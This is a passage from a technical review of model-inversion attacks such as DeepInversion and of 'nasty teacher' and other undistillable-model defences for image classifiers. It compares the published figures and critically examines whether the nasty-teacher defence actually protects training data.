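In *When Model Knowledge meets Diffusion Model*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) applied this measure to 10,000 images they produced by running DeepInversion's official code on a ResNet-34 trained on ImageNet. They compared DeepInversion with their own method, DDIS, which uses Stable Diffusion, a generator trained on a very large collection of pictures to make new ones from written descriptions. DDIS steers each picture towards the classifier's batch-normalisation statistics. It also adds an invented word to the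 description of each class and adjusts the word's meaning until the classifier recognises the pictures.

| Measure | DeepInversion | DDIS |
|---|---|---|
| Inception Score (higher is better) | 9.52 | 15.92 |
| FID (lower is better) | 187.63 | 30.31 |
| Precision (how far generated images resemble real ones) | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Recall (how much of the real images' variety they cover) | 0.09 | 0.77 |

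The Inception Score of 9.52 is far below the 60.6 that Yin and colleagues reported, but the two figures may not be directly comparable. The two teams inverted different networks, and settings that suit one may not suit the other. Kim and colleagues may also have calculated the score in a way that gives lower numbers throughout, since DDIS's much more natural pictures scored only 15.92. The low recall is harder to attribute to the method of calculation, because DDIS reached 0.77 on the same test. By that measure, DeepInversion's images cover less than a tenth of the variety in the real photographs.

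Much of the realism in DDIS's images comes from Stable Diffusion, which could already generate realistic photographs, so the images make the classifier seem to contain more visual detail than it does. But the classifier did contribute information about its classes. When Kim and colleagues prompted Stable Diffusion with "tiger cat", it generated a tiger, but with the classifier's guidance it generated the striped cat that the class contains.

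One of their side experiments shows that a badly chosen loss can produce pictures with mixed classes even when the network is undefended. They chose four ImageNet classes with ambiguous names and adjusted the invented words using only the classification loss from an ordinary ResNet-34. The classifier's average confidence in the intended class was 78%, but it fell to 9% when they added the penalty on the batch-normalisation statistics. They attribute the fall to the stored averages, which cover the whole dataset and so pull the pictures towards a mixture of classes. The experiment adjusted words instead of pixels, so it does not show that DeepInversion would fail in the same way.

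### What a student can learn from the images

Yin and colleagues evaluate their images mainly by how well students trained on them classify real test photographs. The table gives the accuracy of ResNet-18 students on CIFAR-10, where guessing would score 10%.

| Images used for training | Teacher VGG-11 (92.34%) | Teacher ResNet-34 (95.42%) |
|---|---|---|
| Noise optimised for the class score only | 13.45% | 13.61% |
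| DeepDream | 39.67% | 29.98% |
| DeepInversion | 83.82% | 91.43% |
| Adaptive DeepInversion | 90.36% | 93.26% |

The feature term, which compares the images with the stored statistics, made by far the largest difference for the ResNet-34 teacher. When Chen and colleagues distilled a similar ResNet-34 into a ResNet-18 using real CIFAR-10 photographs, the student reached 94.34% accuracy. A student trained only on images from Adaptive DeepInversion came within about one point of that.

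Images do not need to look like the real ones to train a student well. The generator that Chen and colleagues trained in DAFL produced CIFAR-10 images that Yin and colleagues called unrecognisable, but a ResNet-18 student trained on them still classified 92.22% of the test photographs correctly. That is slightly better than the student trained on the recognisable cats and horses produced by plain DeepInversion.

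Chen and colleagues also trained a student on real photographs from CIFAR-100, a companion collection with 100 different classes, using the CIFAR-10 teacher's scores as labels. This student reached 90.65%, which is lower than a student trained on DAFL's unrecognisable images would have reached. Training on handwritten digits gave only 28.29%, and random noise gave 14.89%. Evidently, a student needs inputs for which the teacher's scores are informative, even if those inputs don't look like anything recognisable.

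The same thing happens on ImageNet. In *Dual Discriminator Adversarial Distillation for Data-free Model Compression* (2021), a student network trained on generated images that people could not recognise reached 59.84% accuracy. Its teacher reached 73.27%, and the same student network reached 69.64% when trained on the real photographs. *Conditional Generative Data-free Knowledge Distillation* (2021) suggests that such images look strange because a generator with no real images to imitate tends to produce "semantic rather than natural" ones, which carry the features of a class without looking like a photograph.

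Luo and colleagues trained a generator on a loss much like DeepInversion's and tested which parts of the loss helped the student. Their CIFAR-10 student reached 77.31% accuracy with only the classification loss and the image penalties. It reached 94.61% with only the penalty on the stored statistics, although that penalty doesn't require any image to show a particular class. With the full loss, it reached 95.02%, almost the same as the teacher's 95.05%.

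Heo and Choi trained a student only on inversion images of aeroplanes. With their method, which saves parts of a picture at different stages of the search, the student learned to recognise all ten CIFAR-10 classes reasonably well. With images from ordinary inversion, it did not learn the other nine. Similarly, a student trained by Hinton and colleagues learned about the digit 3 from the teacher's scores on other digits. So a student's ability to recognise horses does not show that its training images contained horses.

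Realistic images do not necessarily train another network well. Yin and colleagues distilled an ImageNet ResNet-50 with 77.26% accuracy into an untrained ResNet-50, using images from several sources and training for 90 epochs on each.

| Training images | Number | Student accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 215,000 | 76.1% |
| Photographs from MS COCO, another dataset | 127,000 | 72.3% |
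| DeepInversion | 140,000 | 68.0% |
| BigGAN | 215,000 | 64.0% |

The student trained on DeepInversion's images was more accurate than the one trained on BigGAN's, even though BigGAN had about three times the Inception Score and supplied more pictures. Yin and colleagues emphasise the 73.8% that a DeepInversion student reached with 250 passes and mixup, a technique that blends pairs of training images, but only the DeepInversion student that reached 68.0% was trained the same way as the students in the other rows.

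The ranking depends on the task. When Yin and colleagues removed half the filters from a ResNet-50 and retrained what remained, BigGAN's images restored its accuracy to 63.0%, compared with 55.9% for DeepInversion's and 60.7% for the adaptive version's. They also trained an ImageNet network to recognise 102 kinds of flower, using synthetic images to stop it forgetting its old classes. Its accuracy on ImageNet afterwards was 68.03% with DeepInversion's images, 68.73% with real photographs and 65.69% with DeepDream's images, most of which other networks had failed to recognise.

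The usefulness of synthetic images also depends partly on the networks involved. Luo and colleagues trained generators on an ImageNet ResNet-50 and used them to train three kinds of student. A ResNet-50 student scored 5.7 points below the same network trained on real photographs, while a ResNet-18 scored 13.8 points below and a MobileNetV2 26.9 points below. Attempts to use the generators with a different teacher generally failed. If the images were useful simply because they looked like the training photographs, the choice of network should matter much less.

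This may partly explain why Kim and colleagues got such poor students from DeepInversion. They distilled a ResNet-34 into a ResNet-18 using 100,000 synthetic ImageNet images, and the student reached 4.67% accuracy. With DDIS's images it reached 41.68%, and with real photographs 43.30%. Even 43.30% is low for ImageNet, so all their students probably had much less training than Yin and colleagues' did. But light training doesn't fully explain the gap, because DDIS's student did nearly as well as the one trained on real photographs. Tuning may also have contributed, since Yin and colleagues had tuned DeepInversion for their own experiments, while Kim and colleagues ran it with its published settings as a rival to their own method. Whatever the cause, a student learned very little from images inverted from an ordinary classifier with no defence.

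### Whether the images match particular photographs

None of the measures described so far could reveal copying. If an attacker extracted the whole training set, the images would get an excellent FID, other networks would recognise them, and student networks would learn well from them. But a method that invented new, equally typical photographs could do just as well. And if one image in 10,000 were an exact copy of somebody's photograph, the averages would hardly change.

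A test for copying has to compare individual images. Yin and colleagues did this for ImageNet's class of hand-held computers. They used the features that ResNet-50 computes just before its final layer to find the training photographs nearest to several synthetic images, and showed the synthetic images and photographs side by side. They reported that the synthetic images differ from their nearest neighbours, and concluded that the method captures the distribution of the training data "as opposed to memorizing inputs".

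This is useful but limited evidence against record reconstruction, because it covers only a few images from one of 1,000 classes. Hand-held computers are a large class of varied objects, and a network might retain more about a small class, or about an unusual photograph that it had to learn individually. The comparison also depends on features that ResNet-50 learned in order to tell classes apart, which may omit the details that distinguish one photograph of a device from another. The nearest photograph by this measure may not be the one a person would choose as the closest match.

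*PRIVET* (2025), which proposes a leakage test for synthetic data in general, makes the same point about all nearest-neighbour tests. It finds that common image features do not give sensible distances for near-duplicates, and that the choice of features limits what any such test can detect. A suspiciously close match is therefore evidence of a leak, but finding no such match is "not a certificate of privacy".

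A synthetic image could closely match a training photograph without being a copy of it, since two photographs of the same model of computer on a white background look alike anyway. To test for this, one could measure whether the synthetic images are closer to the training photographs than to photographs of the same class that the network never saw. If they were no closer, the resemblance would come from what photographs of that class have in common. The earlier comparison between patients inside and outside the warfarin model's training set worked this way.

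Kim and colleagues argue that their method is safe by design because it relies on running statistics averaged over the entire dataset. They say this averaging inherently keeps the details of individual images out of the results, and they cite their pictures as support. This argument holds for the statistics, but DDIS and DeepInversion also use the classification loss, whose gradient passes through all the network's weights. Training adjusted those weights in response to individual photographs, and unlike the statistics, they are not averages. Only testing can show whether they retain details of a particular photograph.

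The images' errors are better evidence. Yin and colleagues admit that their images tend to share colours and backgrounds. The images show a bear's head and the fur and colour patterns of other animals in detail, but the surroundings are just green for grass or blue for ocean. In the CIFAR-10 images from Adaptive DeepInversion, Luo and colleagues noticed that horses, ships and trucks varied in texture while their backgrounds stayed much the same. Kim and colleagues' recall of 0.09 measures this lack of variety.

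Yin and colleagues offer two explanations for the sameness and do not decide between them. The network may have kept only the information needed to tell the classes apart, so that little about the background remains to recover. Or the sameness may come from the attack, because every search starts from the same kind of random noise. If so, a different starting point might bring out more detail, and the published images would understate what an attacker could get.

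The more successful backgrounds are also typical of the class, with clouds around the balloons, water around the catamarans and forest below the volcanoes. Many photographs of these subjects have similar backgrounds, so an attacker who saw them would learn roughly what the training photographs showed, but not which balloon or whose boat was in them. In 2017, two years before DeepInversion, Hitaj and colleagues warned that model inversion may recover only prototypical examples with little resemblance to the actual data. DeepInversion made the prototypes far more convincing, but the evidence still suggests that they are prototypes. Inverting an undefended classifier with suitable settings yields class-typical images, and the clear pictures that Ma and colleagues got from their ordinary CIFAR-10 network are best understood in the same way.

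## How a nasty teacher is trained and what changes inside it

A nasty teacher has the same architecture as the ordinary network that Ma and colleagues compare it with, and it learns from the same photographs and labels. Their training differs only in the loss, so if the defence spoils the inversion pictures, it must do so through that loss's effect on the weights.

### Training one network away from another

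Ma and colleagues call their method self-undermining knowledge distillation. It reverses ordinary distillation: the network moves its softened scores away from those of a normally trained twin. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the steps are:

1. Train a ResNet-18 in the ordinary way, for 160 passes through the training photographs.
2. Freeze its weights. From now on it only supplies scores for each photograph.
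3. Train a second ResNet-18 on the same photographs, with a loss that falls when it classifies them correctly and also when its softened scores differ from the frozen network's.
4. Release the second network, which is the nasty teacher.

In the code that Ma and colleagues published, the normal teacher of step 1 doubles as the frozen network of step 3. The loss for a photograph *x* with label *y* is

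$$\mathrm{CE}\big(p_N(x),\,y\big)\;-\;\omega\,\tau^2\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_N^{\tau}(x),\;p_A^{\tau}(x)\big)$$

where CE is cross-entropy, $p_N$ contains the nasty network's probabilities at temperature 1, and $p_N^{\tau}$ and $p_A^{\tau}$ contain the nasty and the frozen network's probabilities at temperature τ. Because of the minus sign, the loss falls as the KL divergence grows. The weight ω sets how much cross-entropy the network can give up for a given amount of divergence.

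Take a photograph of a cat, with the classes cat, dog and car, a weight of 0.04 and a temperature of 4.

| | Frozen normal network | Nasty network |
|---|---|---|
| Logits | 8, 0, 0 | 8, 6, −6 |
| Probabilities at temperature 1 | 99.9%, 0.03%, 0.03% | 88.1%, 11.9%, 0.0% |
| Probabilities at temperature 4 | 78.7%, 10.7%, 10.7% | 61.1%, 37.1%, 1.8% |

The KL divergence between the two lists at temperature 4 is about 0.275. Multiplying it by ωτ² = 0.04 × 16 = 0.64 gives a reward of about 0.176. The second peak at "dog" lowers the probability of "cat" at temperature 1 to 88.1%, which raises the cross-entropy to about 0.127. The total loss is 0.127 − 0.176 = −0.049. If the second network had copied the frozen one, its cross-entropy would have been 0.0007 and its reward zero. The two-peaked output therefore has the lower loss, and the network still predicts "cat".

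The temperature affects the reward here mostly through the factor τ². At a temperature of 1, the same logits have a larger divergence, 0.589, but the reward is only 0.04 × 0.589 = 0.024, which is too small to offset the added loss.

The nasty network can also differ from the frozen network by being overconfident. On this photograph, logits of 20, 0 and 0 give a reward of 0.119 with almost no cross-entropy, for a total of −0.119, which is better than the total for two peaks. Two peaks do better when the frozen network is itself very confident. If its logits are 20, 0 and 0, complete certainty gives the nasty network a reward of less than 0.01, whereas logits of 20, 18 and 0 give a reward of 0.785 with a cross-entropy of 0.127. A finished network is usually very confident about its own training photographs, and step 3 uses those photographs, so we should expect extra peaks.

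In Ma and colleagues' plots of softened scores for CIFAR-10 images, the normal ResNet-18 has one peak per image, while the nasty one has several, for instance at both "bird" and "dog". Their slides call this pattern "sparse multiple peaks". *Distilling the Undistillable* (Jandial, Khasbage and colleagues, 2022), a study of how to learn from nasty teachers despite the defence, reports that a few wrong classes score almost as high as the correct one and the other wrong classes score almost zero. The high-scoring wrong classes need not resemble the image. Ma and colleagues hypothesise that this pattern misleads students.

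### Which weight they used

For CIFAR-10, Ma and colleagues report an ω of 0.004 for their ordinary distillation experiments, which use a ResNet-18 teacher, and 0.04 for their data-free experiments, which use a ResNet-34. The difference matters because at 0.004 the reward in the example above would be 0.018 against a penalty of 0.127, and the two-peaked output would score worse than a plain copy.

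The smaller figure, 0.004, which Ma and colleagues print for the ResNet-18, is probably a misprint. Jandial and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 nasty ResNet-18 with a weight of 0.04 and say they followed the configurations in the published code. Kundu, Sun and colleagues also used 0.04 for a ResNet-18 in *Analyzing the Confidentiality of Undistillable Teachers in Knowledge Distillation* (2021). The inversion pictures came from the ResNet-34, whose weight was 0.04 in any case.

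For ordinary distillation, Ma and colleagues chose a weight of 0.005 on CIFAR-100 and 0.01 on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, both with a temperature of 20. The weight is multiplied by the square of the temperature, so the factor in front of the divergence is 2 on CIFAR-100 and 4 on Tiny-ImageNet, compared with 0.64 on CIFAR-10. The divergence itself shrinks as the temperature rises, so these factors do not rank the three defences by strength.

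Ma and colleagues also varied the weight on CIFAR-10 from 0 to 0.1. A larger weight made the teacher more harmful to students and less accurate. The example shows why. Logits of 8, 8 and −8, which make cat and dog equally likely, have a divergence of 0.510 and a cross-entropy of 0.693. At a weight of 0.04, their total loss is 0.367, much higher than the loss from copying the frozen network. At 0.1, it is −0.123, which is lower than the loss from copying, so the loss begins to favour outputs that are wrong half the time.

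### What the defence costs in accuracy

The nasty teacher has to stay useful to its owner's customers. Ma and colleagues report these test accuracies.

| Dataset | Network | Normal | Nasty | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 95.13% | 94.56% | 0.57 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-34 | 95.42% | 94.54% | 0.88 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 77.44% | 77.42% | 0.02 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-34 | 76.97% | 76.12% | 0.85 |
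| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50 | 78.12% | 77.14% | 0.98 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNeXt-29 | 81.85% | 80.26% | 1.59 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | ResNet-18 | 58.73% | 57.77% | 0.96 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 62.01% | 60.06% | 1.95 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | ResNeXt-29 | 62.81% | 60.21% | 2.60 |

The paper's introduction gives the accuracy gap as less than 1%, and its discussion of the results gives it as about 2% at most. The gap in the last row is larger than both. On CIFAR-10, the drop in accuracy is small, but it noticeably increases the number of errors because the normal model makes so few. Out of 10,000 test images, the normal ResNet-34 gets 458 wrong and the nasty one gets 546 wrong.

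Other groups who trained their own nasty teachers found similar losses in accuracy. Kundu and colleagues lost 0.48 points with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, nothing with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, and 1.47 points with a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100. Jandial and colleagues lost 0.81 points with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and 0.56 with a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100. The loss is small, usually between zero and two points, but a single figure would be misleading because the differences between groups are about as large as the losses themselves.

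### Whether the internal features are distorted

Both terms of the loss used to train a nasty teacher depend only on the network's final scores. The loss therefore does not require the teacher's internal features to be distorted, meaning that responses inside the network no longer correspond properly to parts of animals and vehicles. Such distortion would be a natural explanation for distorted inversion pictures, and a convenient one for the defence, because DeepInversion's feature term relies on the means and variances of those responses.

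The last layer of a ResNet-18 could produce the extra peaks on its own. The earlier layers reduce the picture to 512 numbers, its features, and the last layer computes each class's logit as a weighted sum of these features plus a constant. For ten classes, that takes 5,120 weights and ten constants. If the average features of the ten classes are linearly independent, as ten lists of 512 numbers normally are, then for any table of average logits there is a choice of weights that produces it. Cat photographs could get a high score for "dog", and ship photographs a high score for "frog", without any change to the earlier layers.

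Ma and colleagues, who built the defence, think that something close to this happened. They used t-SNE, which plots long lists of numbers as points on a plane and tries to keep close neighbours together. The plots of the features just before the last layer were similar for the normal and the nasty ResNet-18, with similar distances between the classes, but the plots of the logits were very different. They infer that their method "mainly modifies the weights in the final fully-connected layer". They do not claim that the defence distorts the features, and their limited evidence suggests that it does not.

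Jandial and colleagues made similar plots for the normal teacher, the nasty teacher, and two more networks. The first of these was trained to differ from the nasty teacher, and the second to differ from the first. They report that both additional networks separate the classes much as the normal teacher does. This supports the view that training can heavily disturb a network's scores while its features still sort the images by class.

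Similar t-SNE plots do not show that the features stayed the same. Any classifier that gets 95% of CIFAR-10 right must have features that separate the ten classes well, so two accurate networks will both produce ten tidy clusters whether or not they have much else in common. t-SNE also discards most of what DeepInversion uses, because it works from relative distances and adjusts its scale to how densely the points are packed around each one. Adding 5 to every channel, doubling all the responses, or shuffling the channels would leave the plot essentially the same, although the stored means and variances would be quite different. The gaps between clusters are also an unreliable guide to the real distances between classes. Finally, the plots cover only one layer and leave out the earlier ones, which hold nearly all of the network's weights and its batch-normalisation statistics.

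Shifted logits are also weak evidence that the last layer changed, because a change in the features can produce the same logits. Suppose the network has just two features. The logit for "cat" is the first feature, the logit for "dog" is the second, and the logit for "car" is minus the second. A cat photograph with features 8 and 0 gets the normal logits 8, 0 and 0. Changing the last layer so that it adds 0.75 times the first feature to "dog" and subtracts the same amount from "car" gives the nasty logits 8, 6 and −6. Keeping the last layer and changing the second feature from 0 to 6 gives the same nasty logits.

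There is also some reason to doubt that the earlier layers stayed the same. In step 3, gradient descent updates every layer, and nothing restricts how far the early ones can change. Kundu and colleagues trained their nasty teachers for the same number of passes and at the same learning rates as the normal ones, starting from 0.1, which is large enough to change a network completely. If the second network also starts from its own random weights, its early layers will differ from the first network's anyway, just as the early layers of two separately trained normal networks would differ.

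Several measurements could settle the matter:

- Compare the two networks' batch-normalisation statistics layer by layer. The same comparison between two separately trained normal networks is essential as a baseline, because the channels of separately trained networks come out in a different order. One can avoid that problem by starting the nasty training from the normal network's weights, or by using a measure that ignores the order of channels, such as one that checks whether the same pairs of photographs produce similar responses in both networks.
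- Freeze everything in the nasty teacher except the last layer, and retrain that layer in the ordinary way on real photographs. If the scores return to a single peak and students learn from them as well as from a normal teacher, the harm to students was in the last layer.
- Run the experiment in the opposite direction. Take a normal network, freeze everything but its last layer, and train only that layer with the nasty loss. If the result is as harmful to students as a full nasty teacher, changing the features is unnecessary.

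None of these experiments would be enough on its own. For example, retraining the last layer might recover good scores even if the features had changed a great deal, as long as they still separated the classes. None would take much computation, since the last layer has only 5,130 numbers to retrain and Ma and colleagues have published their trained networks. Until somebody reports such measurements, the claim that the nasty teacher has "distorted internal features" is a guess, and the modest evidence available is against it.

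### A defence that really does perturb features

In *Defense against Unauthorized Distillation in Image Restoration via Feature Space Perturbation*, Hu, Zheng and Lyu (2025) deliberately distort features to protect networks that repair pictures, for example by removing haze or rain or by sharpening a small image. Such a network outputs the repaired picture, so it has no list of wrong classes to tamper with. The defense is aimed at students that learn by matching the teacher's feature maps, the grids of responses between its layers.

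Their method, ASVP, treats each feature map as a matrix *X* and uses singular value decomposition, $X=U\Sigma V^{\top}$, to write it as a sum of simple patterns, each with a strength called its singular value. It then multiplies the largest singular values by a factor *h* and reassembles the map. In their tests, the defence needed *h* to be at least 100, applied to the top 40% or 60% of the values depending on the task. The disturbance, measured as a sum of squares, is $(h-1)^2$ times the sum of the squares of the affected singular values before amplification, or 9,801 times that sum when *h* = 100.

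No network could work normally with such features, so ASVP disturbs a copy of each feature map and gives the student only that copy, while the original passes to the teacher's next layer. The defence was tested on super-resolution, which enlarges small pictures, and scored with SSIM, which measures structural similarity to the true picture, with 1 being perfect. A ResNet-18 teacher scored 0.831 with or without the defence. A small ResNet-9 student scored 0.764 after learning from the undefended teacher and 0.106 after learning from the defended one. A SwinIR student, which uses attention and can draw on a wider area of the picture, dropped only from 0.838 to 0.706.

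This defence works only if the owner runs the network and controls what outsiders see. Hu, Zheng and Lyu stress that it leaves the teacher's parameters and batch-normalisation statistics unchanged. That is an advantage for the owner, but once the file is public, anyone can run the network without the extra module, read the clean features, and invert the network as if there were no defence. It is therefore odd that they recommend the method for open-source models. A nasty teacher's changes, by contrast, are in the weights, so anyone who copies the file gets them too.

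### Later undistillable teachers

Most later designs, like the nasty teacher, target the scores. Jandial and colleagues observed that a nasty teacher's scores peak at only a few of the wrong classes, and they proposed a successor with more peaks. They froze the nasty teacher and trained another network to diverge from it, using the same loss. On CIFAR-10, the resulting ResNet-18 reached 92.99% accuracy, compared with 94.28% for their nasty teacher and 95.09% for their normal one. Lower accuracy alone might make a teacher worse for students, so they also stopped training a nasty teacher early, at 93.02%. It defended less well than the new design, which suggests that the additional peaks contribute to the defence beyond any effect of lower accuracy.

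Other defences leave the trained network unchanged and alter the probabilities it returns for each query. *ADS-C* (2026), which adapts one such method to classifiers, proposes a sensible minimum standard: the defence should lower the attacker's accuracy by more than it lowers the teacher's, since otherwise it is no better than deploying a worse model. *ADS-C* found this kind of defence hard to use with overconfident classifiers, because a small change to their scores has no effect and a large one lowers the teacher's accuracy too much. Like ASVP, these methods run in the query service, so they give no protection once someone else has the weights.

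Ye, Hamidi and Yang (2025), in *Towards Undistillable Models by Minimizing Conditional Mutual Information*, try to remove the information from the wrong-class scores, whereas Ma and colleagues fill those scores with misleading information. If a network gives every cat photograph the same list of probabilities, a student can learn no more from the list than from the label "cat".

They measure how far a network is from this ideal by its conditional mutual information, the amount that its answer reveals about the particular photograph once one knows the class:

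$$I(X;\hat{Y}\mid Y)=\text{average of }\mathrm{KL}(q_x,\,s_y)$$

Here $q_x$ is the list of probabilities for photograph *x*, and $s_y$ is the average list for all photographs of its class. Suppose a class has two photographs, one with 90% for cat and 10% for dog, the other with 90% for cat and 10% for car. The average list is 90% for cat, 5% for dog and 5% for car. Each photograph's KL divergence from it is 0.069, so the measure is also 0.069. If both photographs had the average list, the measure would be zero.

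An attacker can re-soften the probabilities before using them, which may bring out differences that were too small to matter. Raising every probability to a power α and rescaling the list so that it adds up to 1 has the same effect as a temperature of 1/α, and requires no access to the logits. In an ordinary ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-100, Ye and colleagues found that the measure was highest for powers between 0.25 and 0.75, or temperatures between about 1.3 and 4. They therefore train against the worst case, with the loss

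$$\text{cross-entropy}+\lambda\,\max_{\alpha}\,I(X;\hat{Y}^{\alpha}\mid Y)$$

where $\hat{Y}^{\alpha}$ is the answer after re-softening and the attacker may choose a different power for each class. In practice they try a random sample of powers in each pass and use a smooth formula that gives most weight to the worst of them. They argue that earlier defences, the nasty teacher included, remain open to copying because their scores carry a good deal of information at some well-chosen temperature.

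The training made the networks slightly more accurate. On CIFAR-100, a ResNet-50 reached 78.72% accuracy, compared with 77.81% after ordinary training and 77.31% for a nasty teacher. On ImageNet, a ResNet-34's accuracy rose from 73.31% to 73.69%.

Ye and colleagues also use a stricter standard than Ma and colleagues did. It comes from *Markov Knowledge Distillation*, a 2024 paper by Yang and Ye whose title includes the claim that nasty teachers can be made "fully distillable". Under the paper's definitions, a network resists a distillation method if that method cannot produce a student better than one trained alone with label smoothing, which replaces the label "100% cat" with something slightly less certain. An undistillable network must resist every method. Experiments can refute the claim that a network is undistillable but cannot prove it, and Ye and colleagues acknowledge that they have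 no proof.

Their networks passed against all seven methods tried, though narrowly. On CIFAR-100, a VGG-11 student reached at most 71.87% accuracy when learning from their VGG-16, and 71.94% when trained alone with label smoothing. For a ShuffleNetV2 student of the same teacher, the figures were 72.53% and 72.65%. On Tiny-ImageNet, one margin was only 0.03 points. A slightly better attack could reverse such results. But the design limits what an attacker can gain in a way that the nasty teacher's does not, because scores that hardly vary within a class contain little information to decode.

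*Towards Distillation-Resistant Large Language Models* (2026) applies the idea to language models. It multiplies the logits by a matrix before releasing them and proves that this cannot increase the conditional mutual information. The inequality alone guarantees little, because an invertible matrix removes no information, so any protection depends on the choice of matrix. Anyone with the model's weights can still read the logits before the multiplication.

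Research on undistillable classifiers has mostly not addressed attackers who have the model file. Kundu and colleagues assume the attacker has no access to the teacher's intermediate features. Ye and colleagues test only students that learn from the network's output probabilities, and leave constraints on the features to future work. Jandial and colleagues say a next step is to defend against attackers who have the features or parameters.

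## What DeepInversion produces from a nasty teacher

The claim that nasty teachers protect training data rests on one experiment, which Ma and colleagues describe in a few sentences and illustrate with one figure. The experiment is part of their tests of data-free distillation, where the attacker has none of the training photographs. They report the students' accuracy for DAFL, the method that trains a generator, but show pictures instead for DeepInversion.

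### The comparison

Ma and colleagues inverted two ResNet-34 networks trained on CIFAR-10, a normal one and a nasty teacher. The figure shows a set of images from each network, with one column for each class.

"Undistillable: Making A Nasty Teacher That CANNOT teach students" describes the normal network's images as having high visual fidelity. The nasty teacher's images contain "distorted noises and even false category-wise features", so a column of the figure meant for one class has features of another. The paper concludes that the figure illustrates "how nasty teachers prevent illegal data reconstruction from reverse engineering".

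There is no reason to doubt that the two sets of images look different, but the difference does not show that the defence prevents record reconstruction. Showing that would require an attack that recovers records from the undefended network, and the best evidence is that DeepInversion produces class-typical images from such a network without reconstructing particular photographs. The figure can support the narrower claim that one run of DeepInversion gave worse class-typical images of CIFAR-10 from a nasty teacher than from a normal one.

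### Who could run the attack

The paper's introduction warns that such methods could "recover the (potentially private) training data from black-box models". Slides by Ma and colleagues give DeepInversion as an example of data-free distillation, which they present as a way to clone a commercial query service. The slides also say that the student models in the experiment receive only the teacher's probabilities.

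DeepInversion cannot run against a service that returns only probabilities, because it needs the gradients and stored statistics that only the teacher's file provides. An outsider using such a service could not get DeepInversion images from the normal network either, so comparing the two networks' images gives no evidence that nasty training makes a query service safer.

Someone who does have the file can run the program again with a different target or different loss weights, read the features before the last layer, or retrain part of the network. *When Data-Free Knowledge Distillation Meets Non-Transferable Teacher* (Hong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses similar methods to attack a different kind of protected teacher, and states that it treats those teachers as white-box models.

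An outsider without the classifier's file could try to train a copy on its scores and then invert the copy. An experiment by Frank and Davis (2023), in *Data-Free Knowledge Distillation Using Adversarially Perturbed OpenGL Shader Images*, suggests that this would reveal little. They trained a MobileNetV2, a small image network, on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way. They then distilled it into two students of the same design, one using the real CIFAR-10 photographs and the other using shader images, abstract patterns drawn by short graphics programs. Finally, they ran DeepInversion on all three networks.

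DeepInversion produced recognisable images of a horse, an aeroplane, a truck and a bird from the teacher. Images from the student trained on photographs were slightly less detailed but still recognisable. Those from the student trained on shader images were mostly abstract textures, with a couple of vague shapes that might have been a cat or a car. Yet students trained on shader images can classify CIFAR-10 well, and in another test a ResNet-18 trained this way reached 94.12% accuracy.

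This is probably because the student's batch-normalisation statistics came from shader images, so the feature term pulled the inverted images towards shader textures. If so, inverting a copied model mostly produces images like those used to copy it. Frank and Davis altered the shader images using the teacher's gradients, so they relied on more than its scores, but a ResNet-18 student still reached 93.07% without that step. The experiment also shows that an accurate classifier can give incoherent inversions even when its training loss includes no defence.

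### What the figure leaves out

Ma and colleagues report no measurements of the images. The following are missing:

- **A fidelity score.** There is no Inception Score or FID for either set.
- **Recognition by other networks.** A separately trained CIFAR-10 classifier could show whether an image in the bird column still counts as a bird. If it instead recognised a clear dog there, the nasty teacher would have put the wrong label on a good image, which is a much weaker form of protection than spoiling it.
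- **Recognition by the nasty teacher itself.** Yin and colleagues say that the inverted network correctly classified all the CIFAR-10 images they display, and Frank and Davis say the same of theirs. Without this information, a distorted image could come from a search that failed to reach its target before it stopped.
- **A comparison with the training photographs.** This is the only item on the list that could reveal record reconstruction, and it is missing for the normal network as well.
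- **The settings.** The paper gives no weights for the terms of DeepInversion's loss and does not mention any search for weights that suit the nasty teacher.
- **Repeated runs.** The figure compares one normal network with one nasty one. Two normal networks might also give images of different quality, and the paper doesn't explain how its authors chose the images on display.
- **A student trained on the images.** Yin and colleagues trained a student to 91.43% accuracy on DeepInversion images from an ordinary ResNet-34, so there was an obvious figure to compare with.

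The last omission is the most surprising, because the paper is about distillation. DAFL's images look meaningless but still train a good student, so the distorted images might also have been useful to someone trying to copy the teacher.

Distorted images can also leak other information. *Machine unlearning* tries to remove the influence of some training data, such as a whole class, from a finished network. *Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning* (2026) inverted networks after unlearning and got images close to random noise from a ResNet-18. An attacker could still use these images to identify the removed class, because the network assigned high confidence to images made for the remaining classes and much lower confidence to those made for the removed one.

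No one appears to have published a replication of the nasty-teacher comparison, or a DeepInversion test of any other teacher defended against copying. Jandial and colleagues attacked nasty teachers without real data, but they used DAFL and showed no inverted images. Anyone repeating the comparison can start from the trained networks that Ma and colleagues released. The instructions for their code cover training normal teachers, nasty teachers and students, but not inversion, so anyone using it would have to guess the inversion settings.

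### Extra peaks in the scores

Nobody has established why the nasty teacher's images were distorted. The explanations below are hypotheses, and more than one could be true.

The simplest explanation is that the extra peaks change which images minimise DeepInversion's classification loss. A nasty teacher gives a real photograph of a cat a high score for "cat" and also for some other class, say "dog". The loss is lowest when the network gives all its probability to "cat", so a real cat photograph no longer comes close to minimising it, and the search can reach a lower loss with an image that differs from real cats.

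The two-feature network used earlier to discuss the last layer shows how this could put features of the wrong class into a picture. Its cat logit is the first feature, its dog logit is the second feature, and its car logit is minus the second feature. The nasty version adds 0.75 times the first feature to the dog logit and subtracts the same amount from the car logit. Suppose the second feature is positive for dogs and negative for cars.

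| | Real cat photograph | Image with a lower loss |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 8, 0 | 8, −6 |
| Nasty logits for cat, dog, car | 8, 6, −6 | 8, 0, 0 |
| Nasty teacher's cross-entropy for "cat" | 0.127 | 0.0007 |
| Normal logits for cat, dog, car | 8, 0, 0 | 8, −6, 6 |

For the normal network, the real cat's cross-entropy is already 0.0007, so changing the image gains almost nothing. For the nasty teacher it is 0.127, and the search can remove nearly all of that by lowering the second feature to −6, which cancels a false "dog" score. But cars have a negative second feature, so the normal network would give the new image a 12% probability of being a car.

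The example also leads to a prediction that one could check against the pictures. The foreign features in the cat column should tend to be ones that lower the score of the class with the extra peak, and they need not come from that class.

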